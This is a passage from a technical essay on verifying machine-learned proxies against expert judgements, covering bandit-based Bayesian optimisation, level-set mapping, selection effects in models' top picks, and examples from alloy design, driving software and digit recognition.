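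### Searching several outputs at once

A decision can have several outputs, such as the amounts of 16 phases in an alloy, and the bound may apply to each of them. In that case, Gopakumar and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian process to each output and decide before each test which output to work on. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their algorithm, EXP3BO, combines Bayesian optimisation with EXP3, a bandit algorithm that needs only the payout of the machine just played.

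With C outputs and a budget of T tests, every output c starts with a weight ω_c of 1. The algorithm picks an output at random with probability

p_c = (1 − η)·ω_c/Σω + η/C, where η = √(C ln C/((e − 1)T)).

It then runs one step of Bayesian optimisation on that output. The reward g is the largest deviation found so far on it, and the weight becomes

ω_c × exp(ηĝ/C), where ĝ = g/p_c.

Dividing by p_c compensates for some outputs being tested less often than others. With 16 outputs and 1,000 tests, η is about 0.16, and each output starts with a 6.25% probability of being chosen. If the first output chosen has a deviation of 0.6, ĝ is 9.6, and the output's weight rises to about 1.10 and its probability to about 6.7%. The term η/C gives every output at least about a 1% chance of being chosen at each step, so each can be expected to receive at least about ten tests in total.

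The theory concerns simple regret, the gap between the true maximum and the largest deviation found. Apart from constant factors, the bounds after T tests are:

| Search | Bound on simple regret |
|---|---|
| Round-robin (each output in turn) | √(C·γ_T·ln T/T) |
| EXP3BO | √(γ_T·ln T/T) + √(C ln C/T) |

The quantity γ_T measures how much T tests can reveal about the function. Round-robin search uses only T/C tests on the output with the largest deviation, so C multiplies everything under the root in its bound. In the bound for EXP3BO, C appears only in a second term, which accounts for learning which output is worst. The EXP3BO bound is eventually tighter because γ_T keeps growing with T.

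The proof assumes, however, that the output with the largest deviation can be identified with high probability. The first term of its bound is the rate for a search that spends all T tests on that output, which EXP3BO does not do. An output whose large errors lie in a small region may show none of them in its first ten tests and then get few more. The reward makes this worse because it is the best result so far, so an output with one early success gains weight every time the algorithm returns to it, even if the later tests find nothing new.

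A reviewer of the paper by Gopakumar and colleagues similarly worried that the method explored too little, because the experiments concentrated on a single output. Earlier work that combined a related bandit algorithm with Bayesian optimisation had the same problem. The reviewer also asked why round-robin search was faster in the experiments and ended with competitive results. In the published paper, Gopakumar and colleagues attribute the similar performance on digits to confusion among 2, 4 and 7.

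Another, simpler option for alloys is to update all 16 models after every test instead of just one, because a thermodynamic calculation normally gives the amounts of all the phases at once.

### What a search can prove

The largest deviation that a search finds is a lower limit on the true maximum. If the metallurgist and the proxy had differed by 0.35 on any brief, the bound of 0.3 would have failed, however closely they agreed on the others. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should repeat the question, because a search for large deviations also picks up the expert's lapses. But a largest known deviation of 0.24 doesn't show that the bound holds. In the 2018 alloy experiment, the search raised the largest known error from 0.27 to 0.59, which rules out any bound below 0.59 but doesn't prove that a higher bound holds.

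The regret bound doesn't fill this gap, because we can't use it to certify a particular result. The true maximum is the largest deviation found plus the regret, but the bound on that regret leaves out a constant factor that nobody has calculated for these problems. Gopakumar and colleagues take γ_T to grow like (ln T)ᵈ⁺¹ for the squared exponential kernel. If we set the constant to 1, the first term alone is about 190 with seven inputs and 1,000 tests, whereas the errors in question are around 1. The term falls below 1 only after some 25 trillion tests. The search does much better than this in practice.

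Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, give conditions under which a search can prove a bound. They test the control software of simulated robots, and their result carries over to a deviation f. If μ(x) + √β·σ(x) is below b for every case x, then f stays below b everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

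√β = B + 4ν√(1 + ln(1/δ) + I_T).

I_T is the information that the tests carry about f, and ν now bounds the size of the noise. B is an upper limit on the norm of f, which is higher for functions that are larger or change faster than the kernel leads one to expect. The tester has to know B and the kernel in advance.

With no noise, √β is B. For the zinc example, B = 2 and ℓ = 50 MPa give an upper limit of about 0.27 from 400 to 600 MPa, so five questions are enough to prove the bound of 0.3. If ℓ is 25 MPa, the same five answers leave an upper limit of about 0.45 at 475 MPa, and the proof fails. The answers are compatible with both length scales. Engineers usually estimate ℓ from the tests themselves, so they can't use that estimate to detect a sudden change between two tests.

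The deviation can also be less smooth than the model assumes. An absolute difference has a kink wherever the proxy's answer crosses the expert's, and the largest of several deviations has one wherever a different output starts to deviate most. Ghosh and colleagues tested the search on a simple function with such kinks, the larger of two waves, with a known minimum. The search settled on the minimum within about five steps in all 15 runs when they modelled each wave separately. When they modelled the kinked function directly, it took more than 35 steps, and in five runs it never found the minimum. In one plotted run, the true minimum lay outside the model's 95% confidence band, so a tester who relied on that band would have reached a false conclusion.

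### Narrow peaks

Gopakumar and colleagues consider it an advantage that Bayesian optimisation usually avoids narrow peaks. They compare two deviation functions that differ only around their highest point, which is a narrow peak in one and a broad peak in the other. If the tester tries the same cases on both, the standard deviation σ is the same, because it depends only on where the tests were. But tests on the slopes of the narrow peak give lower values, so the mean is lower there and the search is less likely to go to that peak. They prefer broad peaks because a region of high deviation can help explain why the proxy goes wrong and how to repair it. If the search keeps converging on narrow peaks, they suggest switching to variants that avoid them.

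That advice suits someone who is repairing a proxy, or whose measurements are so noisy that a sharp peak may not be real, but not someone who needs a bound that holds in every case. Suppose the proxy is off by 1.2 percentage points for targets between 470 and 475 MPa, because a new phase appears there and the metallurgist adjusts for it but the proxy doesn't. None of the five tests falls in that interval, so nothing directs the search there, and a customer who orders an alloy for 472 MPa gets the wrong one.

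The submitted version of the paper by Gopakumar and colleagues presented the avoidance of narrow peaks as a theorem. A reviewer objected that the proof was based on an example and worked only for certain kernels, with no guarantee for a periodic kernel, for instance. The published version calls the argument an illustrative example. The reviewer also said that standard Bayesian optimisation eventually finds narrow peaks, and that other researchers had to add features to keep it away from them. In principle, it is good news for assurance that the search eventually finds these peaks, but this may happen long after the budget for expert labels has run out.

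A proxy retrained on the answers from the search needs its own search before anyone can assume that its error is no bigger than before. Retraining changes the proxy's decisions on cases that nobody tested, so it can create a new peak in the error while removing the old one.

### Mapping where the proxy stays within the bound

A firm can still use a proxy that fails on some briefs if it knows where the deviation stays within the bound. It can release the proxy's decisions there and send all other briefs to the metallurgist. Finding that region is a level-set estimation problem, which means dividing the possible inputs according to whether a function is above or below a threshold. *High Dimensional Level Set Estimation with Bayesian Neural Network* (Ha, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) defines algorithmic assurance this way, although three of its authors had also written the 2018 paper on finding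 the maximum.

The usual rule classifies a case as within the bound if μ + κσ is below b, outside it if μ − κσ is above b, and undetermined otherwise, where κ is a chosen multiple. In the zinc example, with κ = 2, the rule classifies a target of 425 MPa as within the bound of 0.3 after the first three tests, since its upper limit is 0.234, and leaves 500 and 550 MPa undetermined. The next test is of an undetermined case, even if its deviation is unlikely to be the largest.

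The search also needs a stopping rule. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) allows a margin of width ε around the threshold, within which cases are considered too close to the threshold to classify. With b = 0.3 and ε = 0.04, the margin covers deviations from 0.28 to 0.32. To decide when to stop, the method calculates an upper bound on the probability of misclassifying each candidate case and adds up these bounds. If 1,000 candidates contribute 0.00005 each, the total is 0.05, and the whole map is correct with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee covers only the listed candidates, and because the probability comes from the Gaussian process, it is only as reliable as the assumptions about ℓ and the kernel.

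A list of candidates can also become very long, since ten values for each of seven elements give ten million alloys. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) proposes a method that searches the continuous range instead, testing the point where the chances of being above and below the threshold are closest to equal.

Gaussian processes become slow as tests accumulate, because computing time grows with the cube of the number of tests. Ha and colleagues replace them with a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each internal weight instead of a single value. They test the case where networks drawn from that range disagree most about which side of the threshold it falls on. As a rule of thumb, they find that this works better than a Gaussian process when there are more than ten inputs and worse when there are fewer.

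They tested the method on DeepPerf, a model that predicts how fast software will run under different settings, using two programs. One had 3,456 combinations of 14 settings, and the other had 13,485 combinations of 33. They set the threshold so that DeepPerf's predictions were within it on 80% of the combinations, and their method mapped this region with a higher F1-score than the older methods did. The F1-score combines the share of cases assigned to a region that belong there with the share of the region that the method finds. A map can have a good F1-score and still mark a fair number of bad cases as safe. The final map also has no undetermined category, because it puts each case on whichever side the network predicts. A firm that used the map to decide which briefs the metallurgist never sees would need a separate check of the safe region.

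On a set of 796 proteins, one of the Gaussian process methods finished classifying after few tests and got many wrong, which Ha and colleagues attribute to a poorly fitting model. A stopping rule based on the same model could also stop too early.

ALT-MAS is designed to estimate a model's overall score from few labels. Ha and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys an image classifier and has plenty of images but few diagnoses. It can't rely on the supplier's figures because its patients differ from those in the supplier's data. ALT-MAS trains a Bayesian neural network on the available diagnoses, predicts the missing ones, and calculates the classifier's accuracy as if the predictions were true. It then asks an expert to label the image whose unknown diagnosis adds most to the uncertainty of that accuracy. The method picks different images if the hospital asks for the accuracy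 on one disease.

To make up for the shortage of labels, ALT-MAS adds artificial ones. A second model guesses which images the classifier gets right, and ALT-MAS uses the classifier's own answers as labels for those images. If that guess is wrong, the classifier's mistakes become labels, and ALT-MAS may overestimate the classifier's accuracy. In tests on MNIST, ALT-MAS usually gave better estimates than a leading method for choosing labels. But for the most accurate classifier, which was right on 92.8% of images, labelling images at random also worked very well. ALT-MAS estimates an average over the test set, or over one class in it, so its result does not limit how bad the worst case can be.

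### Searches for failures in driving software

Engineers who test driving software also want to find rare failures with few tests. They measure a physical quantity, such as the time left before a collision, so they don't need an expert to label each case. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) could therefore compare a search with a complete grid in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*. Their software controls a simulated car approaching a slower vehicle on a two-lane road. They varied the two speeds and the initial gap, with 11 values each, and ran all 1,331 combinations. In 108 of these, either the car left the road or the planner could not find a safe path at the start.

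The search found one failure of each kind in fewer than 100 runs on average when it used Thompson sampling, an acquisition rule that draws a random function from the Gaussian process and tests its highest point. A greedier rule always tested the case most likely to beat the current maximum. When guided by how far the car strayed sideways, this rule missed one of the two kinds in five of ten attempts because it kept testing near the first failure it found. A greedy search for deviations from an expert could likewise use the rest of the expert's time on the first weakness it finds in the proxy.

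Awasthi and colleagues conclude that the search needs one or two orders of magnitude fewer runs than the grid. But the grid maps every failure, while the search stopped after finding one of each kind. Random draws from the same grid would find both kinds after about 37 runs on average, so these failures are too common to show that the search is better than chance. The grid had 19,800 combinations of six inputs, and the rarer kind of failure made up 3.6% of them. One search needed 472 runs to find it. Random draws would take that long about once in 40 million attempts. Alternating between two measures of failure made the search more reliable. The stopping rule also depended on the grid, which had shown how many kinds of failure there were, so a tester without a grid can't know whether a third kind remains.

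Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, look for many distinct failures instead of the single worst. They combine a cheap test, such as a simulator, with an expensive one, such as a real robot. Failures in the simulator may not occur on the robot, so they use a small number of robot tests to correct the simulator's results for nearby scenarios. They first choose scenarios far from those already tested, keep the ones where the corrected estimate predicts a failure, and spread the robot tests among them. Across tasks in driving, grasping and walking, this method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other search methods. A firm could similarly use Thermo-Calc to screen many alloys and ask its metallurgist about a few. It still could not determine from the number of failures found how many are left.

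A search can also find failures that don't matter. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), the main difficulty is finding scenarios that are dangerous but could happen on a real road. For an alloy, the tester has to exclude compositions that nobody would order or that would crack in the mould. Excluding too many compositions is also dangerous, because the bound then won't cover some of the cases the proxy will be given.

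### Why formal verification needs a written rule

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system obeys a written specification for every input in a stated range, so it can't miss even a narrow peak between test points. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a drone that must not fly above 3 metres when its battery is below 30%. With battery level q and height h, the rule can be written as the larger of q − 0.3 and 3 − h, which is positive whenever the drone obeys it. A proof must show that this number is positive in all conditions. It also requires a mathematical model of the drone, and existing methods work only with fairly simple models or few dimensions. In work on driving, *SPHINX* (2026) describes a shift from such specifications to searches, which are more flexible but still depend on hand-made objectives and parameters.

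The developer of a learned proxy has the model, since a neural network is a known formula, but lacks the specification. The requirement that f(x) ≤ b refers to the metallurgist's decision a(x), which exists only as her answers to particular briefs. If she could write a(x) as a formula, her employer could use that and wouldn't need the proxy.

She can still write down partial rules, for example that zinc must stay between 5% and 8%. A proof that the network obeys this rule for every brief would be useful, but a network that always answers 6% would obey it too, however far 6% is from her own choice.

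A rule about how fast the answer may change is more helpful. Suppose a verifier proves that the proxy's zinc content never changes by more than 0.1 percentage points per 100 MPa, and the metallurgist is confident that hers doesn't either. The deviation can then change by at most 0.2 points per 100 MPa. Given the five answers in the zinc example, it can't exceed 0.27 anywhere between 400 and 600 MPa, so the bound of 0.3 holds. The proxy's half of the smoothness assumption is then proven, and the other half is a claim about the metallurgist's own practice. She can judge that claim better than she can judge the norm of a function, though she could be wrong near a composition where a new phase appears.

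## Proxies in materials design

In the zinc example, the tester asked a metallurgist five questions. When Gopakumar and colleagues tested an alloy model in 2018, they used the thermodynamic simulator Thermo-Calc instead, so they could run hundreds of queries.

### The alloy experiment

The researchers chose the 7000 series, a family of aluminium alloys that contained seven other elements in this experiment. They ran Thermo-Calc on 1,000 compositions within set ranges and used the results to train a small neural network with two hidden layers of 14 and 36 units. The network predicts 16 phases, which determine the alloy's strength, from the percentages of the seven elements.

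The first test measured the error on each alloy as the root mean squared error over the 16 phases. The largest error on the training alloys was 0.27. Bayesian optimisation then searched the allowed ranges and found an alloy with an error of 0.59 within about 200 steps.

| | Worst training alloy | Worst alloy in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 0.85% | 0.38% |
| Copper | 2.06% | 6.04% |
| Magnesium | 0.18% | 4.89% |
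| Titanium | 0.88% | 0.48% |
| Zinc | 8.25% | 6.95% |
| Manganese | 0.37% | 0.86% |
| Silicon | 0.56% | 2.51% |
| Error | 0.27 | 0.59 |

The alloy from the search is 22% added elements, compared with 13% for the worst training alloy. It is also unusual for the series, in which a common member, alloy 7075, has about 2.5% magnesium and 1.6% copper. If no customer would order anything like the alloy in the right-hand column, a narrower set of compositions might support a much tighter bound. A metallurgist could judge whether any customer would, but none was consulted for the experiment.

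Part of the rise from 0.27 to 0.59 may not be due to the search, because some increase over the training error is likely however the tester picks the alloys. Even if the network did as well on new alloys as on its training alloys, a random sample of 200 new ones would include one with a larger error than any of the 1,000 training alloys about one time in six (200 out of 1,200). Gopakumar and colleagues report no random sample of that size, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the search.

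They then looked at each phase separately, using EXP3BO to divide the search among the 16 phases. The largest error on a single phase was 0.75 in the training alloys and 1.05 in the search, for a compound of aluminium and manganese labelled AL12MN. As a check, they also ran a full search on every phase, and AL12MN again had the largest error. If the two tests use the same scale and no phase error exceeds 1.05, the alloy with an average error of 0.59 must have large errors on at least five phases. That would suggest the alloy lies in a region the network had hardly learned, and adding training alloys from there might reduce the errors on several phases together.

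Gopakumar and colleagues give no unit for these errors, which can't be plain fractions of the alloy because one of them is above 1. Without a unit, a designer can't convert 0.59 into megapascals of lost strength or compare it with a tolerance.

None of the figures compares the network with a metallurgist's decision. Experts only advised on which 16 phases to include. Even if Thermo-Calc were always right, an error of 0.59 would not show how often a wrong phase prediction changes the composition a metallurgist chooses. She may choose the same composition despite a large phase error, but a small one could change her choice if two compositions are nearly equal. Replacing the simulator with a metallurgist would also make the test take far longer. The phase-by-phase search ran for 1,000 steps, as many as there were training alloys, and answering 1,000 briefs at 20 a day would take her 50 working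 days.

### Models trained on experts' judgements

In *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for Materials Discovery* (2023), Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues trained a model on experts' judgements. They call the method ME-AI and say it is meant to "bottle" an intuition that experts rarely put into words.

The experts had to recognise topological semimetals, materials in which two electron energy bands cross along a line. Researchers study them for possible use in sensors and catalysts. Liu and colleagues considered only crystals with a square net, a flat layer of atoms arranged in a square grid. An expert compared a plot of a compound's energy bands by eye with the pattern an ideal square net would produce. If the pattern appeared at the energies that matter for conduction, the compound was a semimetal.

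Some of the same chemists had already turned part of this intuition into a rule. In *The role of delocalized chemical bonding in square-net-based topological semimetals*, Klemenz, Hay and colleagues (2020) derived rules from atomic distances and the character of the bonds, and used them to identify over 300 potential new topological materials. Their tolerance factor is

t = d_sq/d_nn,

where d_sq is the distance between neighbouring atoms in the net and d_nn is the distance from the net to the nearest atom outside it. When t is small, the layer is relatively isolated and behaves more like an ideal net. A cut-off of about 0.96 separates semimetals from other compounds best, but around t = 1 the two kinds are mixed.

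ME-AI tests whether a model can find this rule from the labels alone. Liu and colleagues described 879 compounds by 12 numbers each, including the two distances and properties of the atoms such as electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts shared electrons). They trained a Gaussian process on 861 of them. Its kernel has the form

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)),

where M is a matrix that the model learns. A large entry in M means that two of the 12 numbers affect the classification jointly. Five pairs stood out. One consisted of d_sq and d_nn, the two distances in the tolerance factor. The other four involved the size or electronegativity of the atoms in the net, and three of them led Liu and colleagues to a connection with hypervalent bonds, which join more than two atoms. Chemists knew that such bonds occur in square nets but had not linked them to topological semimetals.

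Recovering a rule is weaker evidence than measuring deviation on new cases. The model learned from all 861 compounds at once, and the main result is a list of descriptors, without a rate of disagreement on held-out compounds. The experts also helped the model considerably. They included both distances among the 12 numbers. When their first trials with all the compounds showed no strong correlations, they sorted the compounds by structure and trained on two of the groups. Where a compound had no published band structure, they labelled it by analogy with similar compounds, so the model may have learned some of those analogies.

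The journal version, *Materials Expert-Artificial Intelligence for materials discovery* (Liu, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2025), adds a test in which a model trained only on square-net compounds correctly classified topological insulators with the rock-salt structure. The square-net rule can't simply carry over to crystals without a square net, so this result is better evidence that the model learned something general.

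ME-AI also exposed mistakes by the experts. When Liu and colleagues plotted the compounds by tolerance factor and one of the new descriptors, 44 were on the wrong side. They recalculated the energy bands, compared them with the ideal pattern again and corrected the labels of 48 compounds in all (5.5% of the 879), nearly all of which had been wrongly labelled as semimetals. A model that classified every compound correctly would have disagreed with at least that many of the original labels, and so would have failed a 5% bound on disagreement with the experts.

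The corrections could still favour the model. Liu and colleagues rechecked compounds that stood out on a plot of the model's own descriptors, so they would have missed wrong labels that fitted the pattern. Rechecking a random sample of the compounds that fitted would show how many such errors remain. The expert also assigns labels by reading band structures, which are usually calculated, so even here much of the gold standard comes from a simulator.

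Experts can also make the final choice from a model's list. *Expert-supervised-AI Cycle from Hypothesis to Real-World Materials Discovery* reports the discovery of a new solid that conducts lithium ions. A model trained on known compounds ranked combinations of elements by their similarity to those compounds. Three of the high-ranking combinations paired lithium, silicon and sulphur with chlorine, bromine or iodine. The researchers chose iodine because they expected lithium to move more easily among negative ions of unequal size, and this led to the conductor Li₇Si₂S₇I. Nobody can tell how much their judgement added to the model's ranking unless the other two combinations are tried to the same extent. As with the bail decisions in Dane County, the expert's choice determines which outcomes can be observed.

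### How an accurate model makes a bad choice

Experts and software that act on such a ranking look mainly at the top, but researchers usually assess the model on ordinary cases. In *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery*, Amirian, Dale and colleagues (2025) scored 63 papers on seven criteria of trustworthiness, such as whether the model generalises to unseen data and resists noise. The median paper met five, but none of the criteria covers the error on the candidate that the model ranks first. *From Prediction to Physical Meaning in Materials AI* points out that a good test score can also be misleading because the test cases are close to the training cases. A search for a better material often leads away from those cases.

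The selection effect is the rise in a proxy's error when people use its scores to choose which cases to act on. Ma and Zhao (2026) describe it mathematically in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*. Here a(x) is the true value of candidate x, such as an alloy's measured strength, and A(x) is the model's prediction. The model scores N candidates, and the designer takes the one with the highest A(x), called the top pick.

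R² is a common measure of a model's accuracy. It is 1 when every prediction is exact and 0 when the model does no better than predicting the average for everything. Ma and Zhao prove that R² can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when the candidate the model ranks first is the worst one available. Suppose that half of 10,000 alloys have a strength of 600 MPa and half have 500 MPa. The model is exactly right about 9,999 of them but predicts 610 MPa for one of the weak alloys. R² is 0.9995, yet a designer who picks the alloy with the highest predicted strength gets a weak one. A model can also have a very low R² and still rank the best candidate first. If it predicts 500 and 800 MPa for two alloys whose strengths are 500 and 600 MPa, R² is −7, but the ranking is correct.

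Ordinary random errors cause trouble too, even when they average zero. The top pick tends to be a candidate for which the error happened to be positive, and the more candidates the model scores, the larger the luckiest error becomes. If the errors have a typical size of σ and extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, Ma and Zhao show that the average over-prediction of the top pick is at most

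σ√(2 ln(N + 1)).

How close it comes to this limit depends on how much the candidates really differ. The table uses σ = 20 MPa and normally distributed errors. In the middle column all the alloys are equally strong, and in the next their strengths have a standard deviation of 60 MPa, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.89.

| Alloys scored | Over-prediction, equal alloys | Over-prediction, varied alloys | Upper limit |
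|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 MPa | 10 MPa | 44 MPa |
| 100 | 50 MPa | 16 MPa | 61 MPa |
| 10,000 | 77 MPa | 24 MPa | 86 MPa |

The over-prediction is small when the alloys really do differ widely in quality, because a good alloy can then rank first without a prediction error in its favour. But as a design programme succeeds, the remaining candidates become almost equally good, and the over-prediction moves towards the values in the middle column.

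Some models are accurate on most candidates and badly wrong on a few. Let p be the share of candidates that the model over-predicts by more than a tolerance. The chance that a set of N random candidates contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each of 100 candidates independently has a 1% chance of being over-predicted, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. If the model always ranks such a candidate above the rest, its top pick is over-predicted in 63% of searches, even though a random check would find the model acceptable on 99 candidates in 100. With 1,000 candidates, the top pick would be over-predicted almost every time.

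Actual rates can be anywhere below the 63% ceiling. Ma and Zhao trained two ridge regressions, a kind of linear model, in the same way on the same task. They over-predicted 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, but one never over-predicted its top-ranked candidate out of 1,000 beyond the tolerance, while the other always did. On another task, random forests and nearest-neighbour models over-predicted up to a third of random candidates, but became less likely to over-predict their top-ranked candidate as the number of candidates, N, grew. This is probably because both average values from their training data, so they tend to over-predict poor candidates without ranking them first. A linear model, by contrast, can predict values higher than any in its training data.

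### Checking the top picks

Testing random candidates can't distinguish the two ridge regressions, and it takes many tests to guarantee a low failure rate. To guarantee that the top pick from 100 candidates is over-predicted at most 1% of the time, whatever the pattern of errors, the tester would have to show that the proxy over-predicts at most 0.01% of random candidates. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 random tests without a failure.

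Ma and Zhao propose testing the model's choices directly. In each round, the tester draws a new set of 100 candidates, lets the model choose one and measures only that one. About 300 rounds without a failure support the same 1% limit with 95% confidence. Each round needs only one experiment, and scoring the other 99 candidates takes almost no effort. A firm that has to cast an alloy for every round may settle for a 5% limit, which takes 59 rounds without a failure.

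The audit can also produce a guaranteed minimum quality. For example, the tester measures the top picks from 120 sets of candidates and takes the twelfth-lowest result as the minimum. Ma and Zhao prove that, with 95% confidence, at most 20% of future top picks will fall below it. If the twelfth-lowest strength is 540 MPa, a customer who needs 540 MPa knows the risk without knowing how the model works. Like any bound on a share of cases, the guarantee doesn't limit how weak the worst picks can be.

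A designer may also want to know that no available alloy is much better than the model's top pick. This is guaranteed for every possible set of candidates if and only if the model never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values differ by more than the tolerance ε. If it never reverses such a pair, no candidate in the set can be better than its top pick by more than ε. If it does reverse one, the guarantee fails for the set containing only those two candidates.

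Testing for missed opportunities takes more measurements. In each round, the tester measures the top pick from one set and a single fresh candidate, and records whether the fresh candidate is better by more than ε. For sets of 100, showing with 95% confidence that the model misses a better candidate in at most 10% of searches takes 5,990 measurements, even if no fresh candidate beats the top pick by that margin. The audits for over-prediction and for minimum quality need about 250 at the settings Ma and Zhao used. Ma and Zhao prove that no other audit design can reduce the number of measurements needed to test for missed opportunities by more than a modest factor. A metallurgist's employer who can cast a few hundred alloys can therefore test the model for over-prediction and minimum quality, but will usually have to accept that it may miss better alloys.

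An audit result applies only to the trained model and the source of candidates tested. Retraining the model or changing how the designer generates candidates can change where the model errs, so Ma and Zhao treat the result as expired after either change. This is awkward in alloy design, where engineers commonly retrain the model after each round of results. In their work on ruthenium alloys, for instance, Peterson and colleagues checked each round's top picks with Thermo-Calc, but checks from one round don't guarantee the choices in the next.

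The measurements from a failed audit can help repair the model. On artificial problems with known answers, Ma and Zhao corrupted a perfect set of predictions and then corrected them one at a time. When they started with the highest predictions, the model passed the audit again after between 50 and 530 corrections. When they corrected predictions at random, none of the models they tested had passed after 6,400 corrections.

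Labelling only the most promising candidates is a poor way to train a model from the start. On a harder artificial problem, a model trained on the candidates with the highest predictions needed 1,800 labels to pass the audit for missed opportunities, while one trained on candidates spread evenly over the range needed 600. The even spread included regions that looked unpromising, and the model needs data there to avoid overlooking or overrating them. A firm that trains its model only on the alloys its designers liked also lacks this data.

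### Keeping predictions out of certification

According to Ma and Zhao, researchers now report model scores as outcomes, stop searches because the model is confident, and add its predictions to the data as if they were measurements. Ma and Zhao distinguish between using information for proposal (deciding what to try next) and for certification (deciding what to conclude). Predictions may guide proposals without restriction, but they must not count as measurements in certification.

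Suppose alloy P has a strength of 500 MPa and alloy Q has 600, but a model predicts 600 for P and 500 for Q. An engineer keeps a confidence interval around the average of each alloy's logged results and declares a winner when the intervals no longer overlap. If the engineer logs each prediction as a result, the averages are 600 for P and 500 for Q, and repeating the predictions narrows the intervals until they separate. The engineer then declares the weaker alloy stronger, with apparent confidence, without having cast either one.

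If the intervals are calculated only from real measurements, the model can't cause a false certificate. Its proposals may waste castings, but the intervals still contain the true strengths with the stated probability, even if the proposals are chosen to mislead the engineer. If Thermo-Calc results are used in place of measurements, the certificate applies only to Thermo-Calc's output, not to the real alloys.

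Ma and Zhao tested this on 1,152 settings of a machine-learning program. A search guided by a good model needed 94 evaluations to recommend a setting of the required quality, compared with 204 for a random search. A search guided by a model trained only on poor settings did worse than random search for most of the budget, but its reported score was still accurate because it recommended only settings that had been evaluated. When they accepted the same model's choice without evaluating it, the predicted score was 0.43 and the true score was 0.34.

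The rule still allows some uses of predictions in certification. An engineer can measure how wrong the predictions are and widen the intervals to match, as conformal methods do, as long as the calibration reflects how the model chooses. ALT-MAS comes closer to breaking the rule, because some of its labels come from the classifier being tested. In ME-AI, the model only flagged suspicious labels, and Liu and colleagues recalculated the bands before changing any label.

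Confirming that a setting is close to the best can take a very large number of evaluations, even when the model proposes good settings. Ma and Zhao also ran a procedure that uses noisy evaluations to certify a setting whose score is within 5% of the full score range from the best of the 1,152. It was correct in all ten runs but took 480,555 evaluations on average, because settings with nearly equal scores must be measured many times to tell them apart. A metallurgist can avoid this by asking for an alloy that meets a stated strength instead of the best one on the list.

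### What the tests covered

Ma and Zhao tested their theory on machine-learning problems where they could know every true value. The three tasks were to choose among the 1,152 settings, among 576 settings of a support vector machine, and among 15,625 neural-network designs for classifying images. The tests involved no materials or human experts. Evaluating a setting means training a program, which is far easier to repeat than casting an alloy.

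They trained 432 models to predict the results and measured each model's regret, which is how much worse its top pick was than the best of 100 candidates. They then checked how closely each diagnostic's ranking of the models matched their ranking by regret. The share of fresh candidates that beat the top pick had a rank correlation with regret of 0.89 to 0.99 across the tasks and kinds of training data. For R², the correlation was 0.59 to 0.80 on the two tasks with program settings and only 0.33 to 0.38 on the network designs.

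Ma and Zhao acknowledge that the correlations are high partly because an audit with many rounds is close to a simulation of the search whose regret it predicts. With 120 rounds, a more realistic number, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.94, and the audit still predicted regret better than R² did in every case.

They also measured how much work an audited model saves. The aim was to find network designs in the top 1%. Someone who evaluates designs at random needs 100 evaluations on average for each success. With a model picking the best-looking of every 100 designs, about a quarter of its picks were in the top 1%, so each success took about four evaluations, a 25-fold saving. This leaves out the 200 evaluations used for training and the 120 used for the audit. If T is the number of successful designs required, the full cost per success is

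1/0.253 + 320/T.

For 100 designs, this is about 7.2 evaluations each, a 14-fold reduction. For 25 designs the reduction is sixfold, and for fewer than four the model requires more evaluations than it saves. By these figures, a metallurgist's employer who needs one good alloy would gain nothing unless the model already exists or the casting also serves another purpose. The comparison also favours the model because the baseline is random search, which nobody uses to find alloys. Ma and Zhao note that a search guided by its earlier measurements, such as Bayesian optimisation, could narrow the gap.

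The theorems apply to alloys as much as to network designs, but the savings may not carry over. The savings depend on how often a model's top picks turn out to be good, and nobody can infer that rate for alloys from image classifiers. The work is a preprint from August 2026, and its experiment code and full tables were not yet public, so the measured results are harder to check than the proofs.

### The A-Lab

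Ma and Zhao cite a case where experts examined a system's top picks after the results had been announced. In 2023, the team behind the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory, reported making dozens of new compounds within weeks. According to Ma and Zhao, the laboratory relied on rankings from a machine-learning campaign that had screened millions of candidate crystals for predicted stability. Independent researchers later re-examined the same evidence and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known.

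Better accuracy figures for the stability model would not have revealed either problem. If a compound was already known, the prediction that it is stable may well have been right even though the claim that it is new was wrong. If the laboratory misidentified a compound, the error came after the prediction, in interpreting the measurements. The rule that only measurements may count in certification does little to prevent such an error, because a laboratory usually identifies a powder by interpreting data such as an X-ray diffraction pattern. If software matches the pattern to a compound, the match is another prediction and needs its own check.

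Experts could never have checked millions of candidates, and a random sample would have revealed almost nothing about the few that the laboratory reported. But experts can examine a few dozen claims one by one before publication. They can also be wrong, but a dispute over a compound need not rest on opinion alone, because another laboratory can make the compound again and measure it.

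## Proxies in image recognition

A bound on a learned proxy specifies the largest deviation allowed and the range of inputs over which the proxy must stay within it. For the aluminium alloys, the range was a minimum and a maximum percentage for each of seven elements, so anyone could check whether a composition fell inside it. For digits, Gopakumar and colleagues limited the range to images that people can still read, which is harder to check.

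### The digit experiment

The researchers sheared each MNIST image horizontally and vertically by random amounts between −0.2 and 0.2, then rotated it by a random angle between 0° and 360°. A horizontal shear of 0.2 tilts an upright stroke by about 11°, roughly the slant of italic type. They removed the 9s and trained a LeNet-5 network on 54,051 distorted digits, with a mean training error of 4.1%. They then used two methods to search for the distortion with the highest error rate.

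| Search | Horizontal shear | Vertical shear | Rotation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | −0.2 | −0.2 | 3° | 5.7% |
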